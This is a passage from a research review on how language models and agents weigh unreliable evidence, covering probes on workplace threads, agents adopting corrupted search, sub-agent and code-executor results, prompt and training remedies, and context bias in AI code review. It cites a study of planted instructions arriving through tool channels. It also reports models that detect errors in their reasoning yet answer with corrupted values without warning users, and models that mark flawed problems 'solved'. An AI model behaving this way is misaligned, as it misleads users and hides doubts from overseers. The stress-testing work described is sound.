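Pradhan and Goley trained probes on Qwen and OLMo to see what the models represent while they read a thread. For each probe, they averaged the activations for two kinds of message, took the difference between the averages as a direction, and scored new messages along it. One probe separated plausible from specious methods, and the other valid from impossible statistics. They trained each probe on one domain and tested it on another, so that it couldn't succeed by recognising particular phrases.

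The method probe transferred well, with an average AUROC of 0.83 on Qwen and 0.92 on OLMo. The statistics probe scored 0.52 and 0.56, close to chance (0.5), and a more flexible, nonlinear probe did no better. The method result held after controlling for message length and the density of technical terms. So both models seem to have a general representation of whether a method sounds appropriate, but the probes found no general representation of whether the numbers are possible.

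When the models read the analyst's message alone, the statistics probes appeared to transfer, with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88. Pradhan and Goley infer that the thread suppresses a signal the models otherwise have. This is the weakest part of the internal evidence, because the scoring counts a probe as successful even if it gets the answers backwards. Qwen's venture capital probe had a raw AUROC of 0.26 on public health, so it tended to label the valid correlation as the impossible one. The venture capital and marketing flaws also add digits to the text, so a probe could pick up long numbers without any representation of validity.

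At least some of the information also survives in the thread. An OLMo probe trained and tested on venture capital threads separated the impossible interval from the valid one with an AUROC of 0.995. But the models lack a signal that carries over from one kind of flaw to another.

### What causal tracing adds

To test whether the models use the analyst's description, Pradhan and Goley also intervened on the activations. Their method, causal tracing, has three steps:

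1. Run the model on a thread and record its estimate.
2. Add random noise to the input representation of the analyst's description, which changes the estimate.
3. Restore the original activations one layer at a time, and measure how much of the original estimate returns.

Recovery at each layer is (restored − noisy)/(original − noisy), where 0 is no recovery and 1 is full recovery. In Qwen, restoring the description had a large effect in the lower layers. From about layer 46 to 52 of 64, restoring the position where the model writes its answer had the larger effect. The recovery curves for valid and impossible statistics were nearly identical. When most of the other sources agreed with the analyst, the description had almost no causal effect.

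Tracing therefore shows that the model uses the description, and uses it most when the analyst stands alone. It provides less evidence about the statistics, because each curve is a fraction of that condition's own effect. Matching curves therefore indicate a shared route through the network, but not necessarily equal influence. A separate analysis of Qwen's components tested the influence of the statistics more directly, and found no component that pushed the estimate back towards the consensus when impossible statistics replaced valid ones.

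Both analyses made the model answer at once, without written reasoning. The tracing also tracked only the first digit of the estimate, so it could not detect a change from 75% to 72%. Skipping the reasoning may matter little, because the four models that can run with or without it treated valid and impossible statistics much the same in both modes.

### What post-training changes

OLMo's developers publish intermediate versions of their models, so Pradhan and Goley could follow the behaviour through post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. The table shows how much higher the index was for a plausible method than for a specious one, and for valid statistics than for impossible ones.

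| Stage of OLMo 3 | Plausible minus specious method | Valid minus impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Training on preferred answers | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Reinforcement learning, version 3.0 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Reinforcement learning, version 3.1 | 0.61 | 0.06 |

Sensitivity to the method dipped at the second stage and then rose well above its starting level. Sensitivity to impossible statistics stayed close to zero, although its last two values were reliably above zero. This weakness was already present after the first stage, so training on human preferences did not create it.

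Pradhan and Goley suggest that published statistics are nearly always consistent, so a model has little reason to learn to doubt them. The reinforcement learning used problems with checkable answers, which reward reasoning from the given numbers rather than questioning them. Both explanations are plausible, but the study tests neither and follows only one family of models.

### Newer models and real evidence

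The threads are artificial in ways that probably make the models look worse. They always contain four sources, the models have no tools for checking a calculation, and the reply must contain a single number. In real use, an analyst's assistant could report a range or ask where the interval came from. The index also doesn't account for any warning in the explanation accompanying the estimate, although a user who read the warning might discount the figure.

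Later models are much better at rejecting impossible premises, at least when only one source is involved. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on 30 mechanics problems, each made physically impossible by one value or assumption. The prompt contained no warning, but a model could answer "cannot solve". Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30, whereas the older Opus 4.8 rejected seven.

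Three other recent Claude models missed 12 of 90 between them. In all 12 replies the model stated the flaw, and in 11 it answered a corrected problem but still marked the original as "solved". This failure is milder than the one in the threads because the models did not rely on the bad value, but software that read only the status would still miss the flaw.

Official-looking documents can also mislead models outside invented workplace chats. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) describes a study in which errors in realistic hospital discharge notes fooled models more often than errors in social media conversations. A discharge note normally deserves more trust, so it is reasonable for a model to favour one as long as it still checks the content.

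Models can also misjudge how much genuine evidence should count. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol real findings from cancer biology and genetics, one at a time, and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. Both models ranked true hypotheses above false ones more often than chance, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.74, but they changed their estimates by more than each finding justified. In the drug experiments, they also gave too much weight to genome-wide summaries that were only indirectly relevant to the hypothesis.

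## How far agents rely on what tools return

An agent usually calls a tool because it can't get the answer reliably by itself, so it has good reason to accept the result. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured how much tools helped six models. On average, the models answered 53% of factual questions correctly from memory and 94% with accurate search results. On arithmetic, a code executor (a tool that runs programs the model writes) raised their average accuracy from 86% to nearly 100%.

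Models can also make mistakes by ignoring correct tool output. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, studied small open-weight models trained to solve maths problems by writing and running code. In one case the program returned the correct answer, 17, but the model answered 18 because it trusted its own reasoning instead. Such errors made up at least 15% of the wrong answers for every model and problem set. The researchers reduced them by measuring how confidently a model had written its code, then inserting a message instructing it to accept the output if confidence was high and rethink if it was low. This raised average scores by 4.1 to 7.5 points without retraining.

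Tools can return wrong or incomplete results without any error message. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse collection of scientific tools, warns that a working connection to a tool can still give the agent only part of what it needs. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) cites a production system in which an agent mistook a saved error page for real content and built a confident, fabricated analysis on it. A person reading the output was the first to notice 70% of that system's silent failures.

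### Adoption and override

Researchers can measure how much an agent relies on a tool by planting a false value in the tool's results and checking whether the agent's final answer uses it. Yang and colleagues define the adoption rate as the share of cases in which it does, counting only those where the planted value appeared in a tool result. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

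Suppose an agent receives a false search result on each of 100 questions and repeats it in 70 answers, an adoption rate of 70%. Without search, it can answer 50 of the questions, and it repeated the false result on 30 of those, so its override rate is 30/50, or 60%. The other 40 adoptions were on questions it couldn't answer reliably, where trusting the search result was probably its best option, so the adoption rate alone doesn't prove that an agent trusts search too much.

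A high override rate shows that bad results displace correct answers, but it doesn't quite prove that the model trusts the tool too much. As the first section's calculation showed, a model should side with a tool that is clearly more reliable than itself. It will then sometimes abandon a correct answer when the tool is wrong, and an experiment that corrupts every result tests only those cases. The evidence of excess trust is stronger when the result is absurd or when the model's own working contradicts it.

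### Fourteen models and three tools

Yang and colleagues tested 14 models from the Qwen, Gemini, Gemma, GPT, DeepSeek and Muse families. They let each tool run normally, then changed only the part of its result that was relevant to the answer.

- **Web search.** The models answered 418 factual questions, and another language model rewrote the search results to support a wrong answer. For the German chancellor, the plausible version named a former chancellor, Olaf Scholz. Two cruder versions gave the answer to an unrelated question ("11") or an invented name ("Teslan Fengrave").
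- **Sub-agent.** The models had to summarise research papers and novels using short reports from another language model. The plausible version replaced a main claim with a false one, for example that the Transformer relies on convolution instead of attention. The other version kept the true claims and added a false one.
- **Code executor.** The models solved 300 arithmetic problems, and the researchers changed every number that the executor printed.

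They altered the code executor's output by multiplying or dividing each number by *r* = 1 + *p*/100, and on half the problems they also reversed its sign. *p* was between 1 and 100 in the plausible version and between 101 and 10,000 in the version with larger errors. For example, *p* = 25 turns an output of 200 into 250 or 160, or into −250 or −160 if the sign is reversed.

The table shows averages over the 14 models.

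| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption of plausible errors | Override by plausible errors | Adoption of other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% | 12.6% (unrelated answer), 36.9% (invented answer) |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 27.3% (added claim) |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% | 24.5% (larger error) |

The models checked plausibility to some extent. They adopted 56.3% of the plausible numerical errors that kept the right sign but only 14.7% of errors that reversed it. They also adopted a smaller share of errors on addition (13.0%) than on logarithms (57.1%), which are harder to check by hand. In search, they adopted what the tool returned more often for facts that change quickly (76.6%) than for facts that never change (59.7%), which is appropriate because a model's knowledge may be out of date.

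The override rate was above 50% even for facts that never change. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading altered search results. Search engines are generally reliable, but that doesn't excuse a model reporting "11" as the German chancellor.

Resistance to one tool's errors didn't carry over to the others. Muse Glimmer adopted only 4.9% of the plausible errors from the code executor, while GPT-5.4 nano adopted 60.4%. But Muse Glimmer adopted 67.7% of the plausible errors in search results.

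In tests of longer tasks, the override rate was 47.3% on questions that required several searches and 21.4% on arithmetic word problems. It reached 91.9% on multiple-choice questions about long documents, but this figure is hard to interpret. The models never saw the documents, and a model guessing independently among four options would pass the test for "knowing" an answer about 16% of the time. When a task combined a looked-up fact with a calculation and both tools were wrong, average accuracy fell from over 98% to between 20% and 26%.

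### Stronger models

Yang and colleagues repeated the search test with four stronger models on 90 of the questions. Each model answered each question only once without search, so the override rates are less certain than those above.

| Model | Correct without search | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.9% | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.6% | 49.2% | 40.0% |
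| Grok 4.6 | 70.0% | 48.9% | 34.9% |

All four models adopted the false answer about half the time. The differences between them mean little, since the 95% interval for Sonnet's override rate runs from 13.6% to 54.5%. The test didn't include later models such as Claude Opus 5.5 or the GPT-6 series.

### The same number from a tool and from a user

For six of the models, Yang and colleagues also presented the false information either as something the user had found or under the heading "Context:". The table shows average adoption rates.

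| Information | As a tool result | From the user | Under "Context:" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Sub-agent reports | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Code executor output | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

The sharp contrast for the code executor fits Chen and colleagues' finding that Llama rejected an error far more often when it came from a user than from a calculator. These results alone do not show that models trust a calculator more than twenty times as much as a person.

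But Yang and colleagues caution that the conditions also differ in whether the model has a tool and in how the interaction proceeds. With the executor, the prompt told the model to solve the problem with the tool, so it could write a line of code and copy the output without doing any arithmetic. Without a tool, the model has to work out the sum itself, and then has its own result to compare with the user's number. This difference, rather than trust in the source, could explain much of the gap.

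*Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026) shows how much the experimental setup can matter, although it measured whether models obeyed planted instructions, not whether they believed what a tool returned. For GPT-OSS 120B, attacks succeeded 35.0 percentage points more often when the instructions arrived through a tool than when they arrived in a chat without tools. The gap shrank to 10.5 points when the model also had tools in the chat.

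### Doubts that don't reach the answer

Models often show signs of noticing that something is wrong. Nearly all of them called the code executor more often when its output was corrupted. Rerunning the program didn't help, because the researchers applied the same factor to every output for a given problem. The same wrong number came back, which seemed to confirm it. A better check was to print a known number, such as 1, and see whether it came back changed.

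Yang and colleagues also examined the final reasoning in runs where the model adopted a plausible error. Two Qwen models provided their full reasoning. With the code executor, this reasoning included mention of a conflict in 87.9% and 96.0% of these runs and the correct value in 73.0% and 64.2%, yet the models still answered with the corrupted number. The "conflict" label also covers remarks about rounding or formatting, so the presence of the correct value is stronger evidence that the models detected the error. The rates for GPT-5.4 mini and nano were much lower, but these models provided only summaries of their reasoning, which may omit such doubts.

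Across search and the code executor, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted an error warned the user that the result might be unreliable. Muse Glimmer gave most of the warnings, and without it the rate was 1.5%. Pradhan and Goley found a similar pattern in workplace threads, where models detected problems but did not discount the information. The consequences are worse here because the user gets the wrong value without being told of the doubt.

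Other studies find the same gap between noticing and acting. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents kept using a source they had judged useless, even when they could see a running count of those judgments. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected faults into multi-step tasks such as booking travel and managing files. Agents treated an explicit error message as a problem in 91.3% of trials and a plausible wrong value in 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault, so the 58.8% figure overstates their sensitivity to wrong values.

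### Prompts that ask for a check

Yang and colleagues tested three additions to the prompt on the same six models:

- "Compare" told the model to weigh the tool's result against what it already knew and the constraints of the task.
- "Verify" told it to make one substantially different check whenever a result conflicted with its knowledge.
- "Disclose" told it to report any conflict to the user and explain which claim it had used.

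The table shows accuracy when the tool was right and adoption when it was wrong.

| Tool and measure | No addition | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search: accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Web search: adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent: accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent: adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code executor: accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
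| Code executor: adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

Compare reduced adoption the most in two of the three settings, but it made models less accurate when search results and sub-agent reports were correct. In search, almost all of the drop in accuracy came from one model, Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. Far fewer of its runs with corrupted search contained the planted answer, so it may have searched less. Verify barely reduced accuracy and is the better default. Adoption is a poor test of Disclose, because an agent can report a conflict and still choose the wrong value.

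The search figures slightly overstate the prompts' effect, because the prompts also changed which questions led to a corrupted result. On matched questions, the Compare prompt lowered adoption in search by 5.3 points and the Verify prompt lowered it by 4.0.

However, Verify had little chance to succeed because the researchers also corrupted the follow-up searches, so a model that looked for independent evidence found the same false answer. Verify might help more when an agent has an accurate second source.

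Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, show why access to clean evidence matters. Their agents answered questions about small data tables while a program altered their query results, for example by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong shop. The tables stayed correct, but the altered results lowered success by 26 to 39 points across three agent frameworks. When only the first result was false, running the agent a second time was a strong remedy, even without an instruction to verify. When later results could also be false, agents sometimes checked and still adopted the wrong answer. Any test of a verification prompt should therefore include a plain retry for comparison.

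Whether a model is required to check its work also affects how often false tool results mislead it. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 31 maths problems. One false tool result reduced accuracy from 100% to 72.4% for Haiku and 81.5% for Sonnet. When the harness required the models to review their work before submitting it, both returned to 100%. Each model wrongly challenged a correct result on only one of the 31 problems, and still got the answer right.

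When the models could choose whether to call a separate verifier, they did so in only 26 of 109 runs, and accuracy stayed between 79% and 85%. The perfect scores under compulsory review probably overstate its benefit, because the problems were easy enough to solve without a tool and a repeated call returned the true value. In Kraishan's harder tasks, telling agents in the prompt to check each result did not change how often they noticed a fault.

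The harness can also check tool results itself. In *Outcome Monitors*, a program compares each result with rules about what the tool normally returns. When a result breaks a rule, the program adds a warning and a list of alternative tools. This helped agents complete more tasks, and the benefit seemed to come from the list of alternatives rather than the explanation of what was wrong.

### Labels on search results

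Search providers could label their results to tell agents how far to trust them. Yang and colleagues added either a source (Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X) or a reliability rating to corrupted search results, and told the six models to consider it. Average adoption of the corrupted results was 75.4% with no label, 70.3% with "Low" reliability and 74.9% with "High". Numerical ratings had a smaller effect, with adoption at 71.5% for a rating of 0.10 and 73.7% for 0.95. Adoption was similar for all four sources, ranging from 71.1% for X to 72.4% for Wikipedia. None of the labels had a significant average effect when the models weren't told to consider them.

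These effects are small for such plain warnings. One likely reason is that every result in a search carried the same label, so a model that distrusted them all had no better source to use. Ahdritz and Kleiman's models likewise relied on fan fiction when they had no other source. Yang and colleagues tested the labels only on false results, so the harm from marking a correct result "Low" is unknown.

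### Training and steering

The researchers also tried to train the habit into three open-weight models, using four recipes:

- fine-tuning on successful runs with correct search results;
- the same fine-tuning, plus examples of resisting false results ("recovery");
- direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer a response that resists a false result over one that adopts it;
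- group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that here rewarded correct answers after both true and false results.

Each cell shows the change in accuracy when search was right, then the change in how often the wrong answer was adopted when search was wrong, both in percentage points. A good recipe would leave accuracy nearly unchanged and greatly reduce adoption of wrong answers.

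| Recipe | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −1.2 / −1.2 | −11.0 / +12.1 | −7.2 / −6.1 |
| Fine-tuning with recovery | −2.2 / −4.5 | −8.9 / +9.7 | −3.6 / +4.4 |
| DPO | −1.7 / −4.8 | −0.7 / −1.4 | −0.2 / −1.1 |
| GRPO | −0.7 / −2.5 | +0.2 / +2.4 | 0.0 / +0.8 |

Only DPO lowered adoption in all three models without a large loss of accuracy, and two of its three reductions were too small to distinguish from chance. A fifth method, in which a smaller Gemma model learned from a teacher model, slightly raised adoption and cut accuracy with correct results from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%.

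The training sets contained only 64 examples of recovery and 327 preference pairs. Qwen generated the fine-tuning examples for all three models, which may explain why the other two lost more accuracy. The results therefore don't rule out success at a larger scale or with a different target. For example, *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) trains tool-using agents to state their confidence accurately.

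Activation steering changes a model's internal activations while it runs, without retraining it. Yang and colleagues first trained probes on cases in which a model had accepted the code executor's output. The probes separated true outputs from false ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.993, so the models' activations differed even though the models had accepted both. The researchers then computed the average difference between activations after false and true outputs, and added some of it to the model's activations while it answered 100 new problems.

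A small dose helped Qwen3-30B. Adoption fell from 58% to 45%, accuracy with false outputs rose from 23% to 29%, and accuracy with true outputs stayed at 100%. The largest dose cut adoption to 3% but also cut accuracy with true outputs to 10%, so it mostly impaired the model.

The other two models gained little, since lower adoption doesn't help if the model replaces the false answer with another wrong one or with none at all. In Gemma, the small dose lowered adoption from 28% to 25%, but accuracy when given false outputs also fell, from 17% to 7%. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest dose lowered adoption by 15 points, but the share of runs without a usable answer rose by 18 points.

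### Deferring to a learned tool

A calculator is almost always right, but many tools are trained models that often make mistakes. *When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) studied one such tool, a graph neural network that predicts a research paper's subject from its text and its place in a citation network. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, could ask the tool for a predicted subject, a score indicating that the prediction might be wrong, and the strength of links to other papers.

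The agent gave the same answer as the network 97.6% to 99.2% of the time, although the network was right on only 30% of the hardest papers and 71% of the easiest. In 83% of cases the agent made one call and did not check the warning score.

To estimate the loss in accuracy, Wang and Vemuri compare this agent with an ideal chooser that picks the best answer for each paper from three agents: one with the network, one that could look up the subjects of neighbouring papers, and one with no tool. The chooser beat the agent with the network by 12 to 22 points. On the easiest papers, the agent that looked up neighbours was right 81% of the time.

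The agent with the network had no tool for looking up neighbours' subjects, so Wang and Vemuri overstate its fault when they describe these alternatives as available but unused. Its real alternative was its own judgement, and without tools the same model scored only 16% on the hardest papers and 42% on the easiest. Deferring to the network was much better than ignoring it. Two other models of about the same size, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, agreed with the network only 53% and 60% of the time, and scored 32% and 36% where the network scored 49%.

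The agent's main failure was not using the warning score, though choosing better is hard even for software designed to do it. A simple rule that switched to the neighbour lookup when most neighbouring papers shared a subject raised accuracy on the easiest papers from 71% to 83%, but lowered it on the others, with no overall gain. The best methods using four standard signs of uncertainty closed at most about a third of the gap to the ideal chooser.

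### Is a misleading tool worse than none?

Studies usually compare an agent's accuracy with a bad tool to its accuracy with a good one. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) added a condition in which the agent could make the same calls but received no evidence back, so it had to rely on its own knowledge. The prompt, available actions and number of steps stayed the same. When the tools were misleading, search returned paragraphs from the wrong pages and the calculator's answers were off by roughly 10%.

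| Task and model | Accurate results | No evidence | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions), Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER (checking claims), Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| GSM8K (maths with a calculator), Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

The HotpotQA scores measure word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers. In every case the agent did worse with misleading results than with none. Results that were on topic but lacked the answer were nearly as harmful, with Qwen scoring 9.5 on HotpotQA. But the harm depended on whether the misleading results continued. Qwen scored 39.1 when only the first search was misleading and later ones were accurate.

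These figures show that a bad tool can harm performance, but not that the agents accepted what it returned. The wrong paragraphs didn't give a particular false answer for the agents to adopt. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps, which suggests that it kept searching until it ran out of steps. An agent that had stopped using the tool sooner and answered from memory would have scored far better.

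Qwen's early expressions of uncertainty were associated with failure rather than recovery. A warning that tools might be unreliable raised HotpotQA scores by only 1.4 to 5.7 points. Zhang and colleagues also had the harness run each search twice and discard the results if they disagreed. When 70% of results were corrupted, this filter blocked every false result for Qwen but raised its score by only 5.9 points, and it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 4.8 points.

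This seems to be because an agent needs another way to answer after it rejects a result. At that corruption rate, the filter raised Qwen's success by about 28 points on questions it could usually answer from memory. On questions it couldn't answer from memory, success fell by about 3 points, which could be due to chance.

### Do stronger models defer more?

Wang and Vemuri report that deference grows with capability. Average agreement with the graph network rose from 60% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to 97% at 3 billion and 98% at 7 billion. Yang and colleagues found the reverse in most cases. Their 14 models include five pairs of a larger and a smaller model from the same family, each tested with three tools. The larger model adopted fewer plausible errors in 13 of the 15 comparisons. A Qwen model also adopted fewer of these errors with every tool when it was allowed to reason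 before answering.

The two results are compatible, because the studies measured different things over different ranges of model size. Agreement counts every answer that matches the tool's, including correct ones, whereas adoption counts only planted errors. The increase Wang and Vemuri found ends at about 3 billion parameters, and the smallest model whose size Yang and colleagues give has 12 billion. Below 3 billion, a model that departs from the tool's answer may just be using the tool badly. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 12 to 28 points lower than the network it was consulting.

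Larger models also have more knowledge to check a false result against. On the graph task, even the 7-billion-parameter model had little relevant knowledge, so deferring to the tool was sensible. On factual questions and arithmetic, the larger models could often work out the answer themselves. GPT-4o is an intermediate case, as it coped well with a single misleading search result but did very badly with repeated ones.

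The most likely pattern is that deference rises as models learn to use a tool, then falls as they become able to check its output. None of these studies tests this directly. A direct test would need a single family of models, from the smallest to the most capable, working on one task with a tool whose error rate the researchers control.

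## Author names, commit messages, comments and scan reports in code review

A model reviewing code has an advantage over an agent that repeats a false search result, because the code it has to judge is in its input. If a comment in the invoice project describes the date function as rejecting empty input, the model can check by reading the function. It can't check the comment "reviewed, safe" or the senior developer's name on the commit this way, because neither describes anything in the code.

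In a code review, a developer or a model examines a proposed change before it becomes part of a project. The contributor usually submits the change as a pull request with a title and a description, and review tools pass much of this text to the model. According to *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026), PR-Agent's prompt includes the title, description and branch name with the changed code, and CodeRabbit's also includes commit messages and scanner verdicts.

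| What comes with the code | Who writes it | What the model can check in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | The contributor or earlier developers | Claims about what the code does, but not claims of past approval |
| Title, description and commit message | The contributor | Whether the change does what they describe, but not why or who agreed to it |
| Author's name and rank | The contributor's software supplies the name, and the employer or platform may add a rank | Nothing |
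| File and branch names | The project and the contributor | Whether the contents fit the name |
| Scanner results | The scanner, or anyone who pastes in a report | Claims about a particular line, but not a bare "passed" |

The name on a commit is only a claim about who wrote it unless a cryptographic signature authenticates it, and Shahriar and colleagues cite research in which 95.4% of users did not sign their commits. A scan report is more trustworthy if the harness ran the scanner than if the report arrived in a commit message.

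Much of this text also comes from the person who wrote the code, so it may share the code's mistakes. A developer who misunderstands time zones will probably make the same error in the function, the comment and the commit message. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) found that accurate comments can help models repair bugs. But when the comments were generated from the buggy code, every model did the same or slightly worse.

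### Junior and senior authors

An author's rank could be useful evidence if senior developers write better code on average. It should matter less to a reviewer who can read the code, but it influences people even then.

Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review the same four pieces of code. For each engineer, the researchers randomly varied whether the code's author appeared as a Level 1 or a Principal engineer, and whether the commit message disclosed AI use. The senior label raised ratings of the code by 0.15 and of the author's competence by 0.18, on scales built from items with a standard deviation of 1. It didn't change how many comments the reviewers left.

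Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect. Nearly all participants (97.8%) used AI to write code, so the result may not hold for people who don't. The researchers also didn't check whether each participant had noticed the disclosure.

An engineer's rank probably carries some information too. An earlier study of more than two million Google code reviews found that senior engineers had about 62% lower odds of strong pushback than junior ones. Butler and colleagues estimate that bias in judging identical code could explain about a third of that difference. The estimate is rough, because it compares ratings in an experiment with pushback at work, but it suggests that differences in the code or the tasks could explain some of the rest.

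### The same code in different contexts

Shahriar and colleagues ran a similar experiment on eight models. They changed only the text around each function, then asked the models whether the function contained a flaw an attacker could exploit. The C and C++ test set had 435 vulnerable functions and 435 safe counterparts. The 970 Python and 1,242 Java functions were all vulnerable.

The researchers varied three kinds of context, each with a reassuring and an alarming version:

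- **Author.** The code came from a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer.
- **Task framing.** The prompt mentioned the benefit of recognising safe code or the cost of missing vulnerable code.
- **Prior verdict.** An automated analysis had marked the code "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE".

They also tested a second wording of each. In this version, the author was described as a long-time or first-time contributor, the task was to verify that code follows security guidelines or to find violations, and the verdict was a passed or failed check.

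The next table gives results for the first wording. For each model, it shows the percentage of vulnerable C and C++ functions flagged with the alarming version minus the percentage flagged with the reassuring version.

| Model | Author | Task framing | Prior verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | +12.6 | +36.3 | +9.2 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | +17.6 | +35.0 | +40.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +16.9 | +19.8 | +25.4 |
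| Qwen3 Coder Next | +21.6 | +25.5 | +27.7 |
| Mistral Small 3 | +23.5 | +29.7 | −9.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | −4.4 | +21.5 | −9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 | +13.6 | +28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.8 | +19.9 | +4.3 |

Because models flag different shares of vulnerable functions with a neutral prompt, Shahriar and colleagues divide each gap by that share to calculate susceptibility. LLaMA 4 flagged 91.3% with the neutral prompt and had a framing gap of 36.3 points, so its susceptibility to framing was about 40%. Averaged over models, languages and wordings, susceptibility was 33.2% for task framing, 23.5% for prior verdicts and 18.4% for the author's reputation.

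Author reputation affected the five open-weight models about six times as much as it affected the three commercial ones. Some models also reacted in the direction opposite to what the cue suggested. GPT-5.2 flagged 90.1% of the vulnerable functions with the neutral prompt, but only 81.1% when an earlier analysis had marked them "VULNERABLE".

Claude's small author gap is the net result of differences in both directions. It flagged 12 vulnerable functions only when the junior developer was named as the author and 15 only when the security engineer was. Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as two opposing biases, but ordinary variation between runs could produce a similar pattern. The evidence that naming any author mattered is clearer. Claude flagged 73.1% of vulnerable functions when no author was named, 82.5% when the junior developer was and 83.2% when the security engineer was.

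### Flagging more code without finding more flaws

The rates at which models flagged vulnerable and safe functions rose and fell together. Across 48 combinations of model, context and wording, each extra percentage point of vulnerable functions flagged came with an extra 0.99 points of safe functions flagged. This suggests that alarming contexts didn't make the models read more carefully, which should have led them to flag more vulnerable functions without flagging many more safe ones. Shahriar and colleagues compare the context to a volume knob that makes a model more or less willing to answer "vulnerable".

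The explanations given with the verdicts support the same conclusion. GPT-5.2 missed nine vulnerable functions both when the prompt was neutral and when it described the author as junior, but flagged them when it described the author as an expert. The model identified the real flaw in only two of the nine and was partly right about two more. In the other five, it reported a problem that didn't exist.

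However, even with the neutral prompt, the models could hardly distinguish the vulnerable functions from the safe ones. LLaMA 4 flagged 91.3% of the vulnerable functions and 90.8% of the safe ones, and Claude flagged 73.1% and 63.5%. When a model can't tell two groups apart, anything that makes it flag more code will raise both rates equally. The results show that context didn't give the models an ability they lacked, but they are weaker evidence of how context affects a reviewer that can find the flaws.

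A change in willingness to flag code isn't always a mistake, although Shahriar and colleagues argue that sensible use of the context would not raise false alarms. A reviewer who remains unsure after reading a function should be more suspicious if its author often makes mistakes, and this suspicion will also fall on the author's safe code. A team also has the authority to tell its reviewer that false alarms are a serious problem. The sentence about the benefits of recognising safe code cut LLaMA 4's detection from 91.3% to 54.0%. Few teams would intend so large a drop, but the experiment doesn't establish how large a change would be right.

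Context mattered more when the flaw was harder to see. The author's reputation changed detection by an average of 17.0 points for flaws that require following the program's state, such as division by zero, and 8.6 points for flaws with a recognisable pattern. One would expect this if models rely on the context when they can't identify a flaw from the code alone.

### False assurances and false alarms

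A scan report that marks a whole function "SAFE" gives the model nothing specific to check. Scanners can also make more precise claims, such as that line 11 keeps an index within bounds. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether models check such claims, using 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each made up of a vulnerable function and its fixed version.

They wrote an analyser that lists the risky operations in a function, such as reading from an array. For each operation, its notes give the conditions that always hold there and anything the function fails to guarantee. The fix identifies which notes are relevant to the vulnerability. From this, Liu and Gao made six conditions:

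1. no notes;
2. all the analyser's notes, which are true;
3. only the true notes about operations near the fix;
4. only true notes about other operations;
5. a false assurance, which tells the model that the check missing from a vulnerable function is present;
6. a false alarm, which tells the model that a check in a fixed function is missing.

A careful reader could disprove the false notes from the function alone. Liu and Gao ran 16,572 audits with 11 model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI, though they did not test every configuration in every condition. The main comparisons used 187 of the pairs.

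Showing the models all of the true notes raised accuracy by only 2 points in both configurations that Liu and Gao tested, and the 95% interval for the first ran from −3 to +7. In a preliminary study on small Python programs, the model had made no mistakes in 337 claims about program structure, so the notes may have added little to what the models could already work out from the code.

False notes had a larger effect, but the effect depended on what they claimed. For the first four configurations, the table compares false notes with true notes about the same operations.

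| Model | Vulnerable functions detected: true notes | With false assurance | Fixed functions cleared: true notes | With false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
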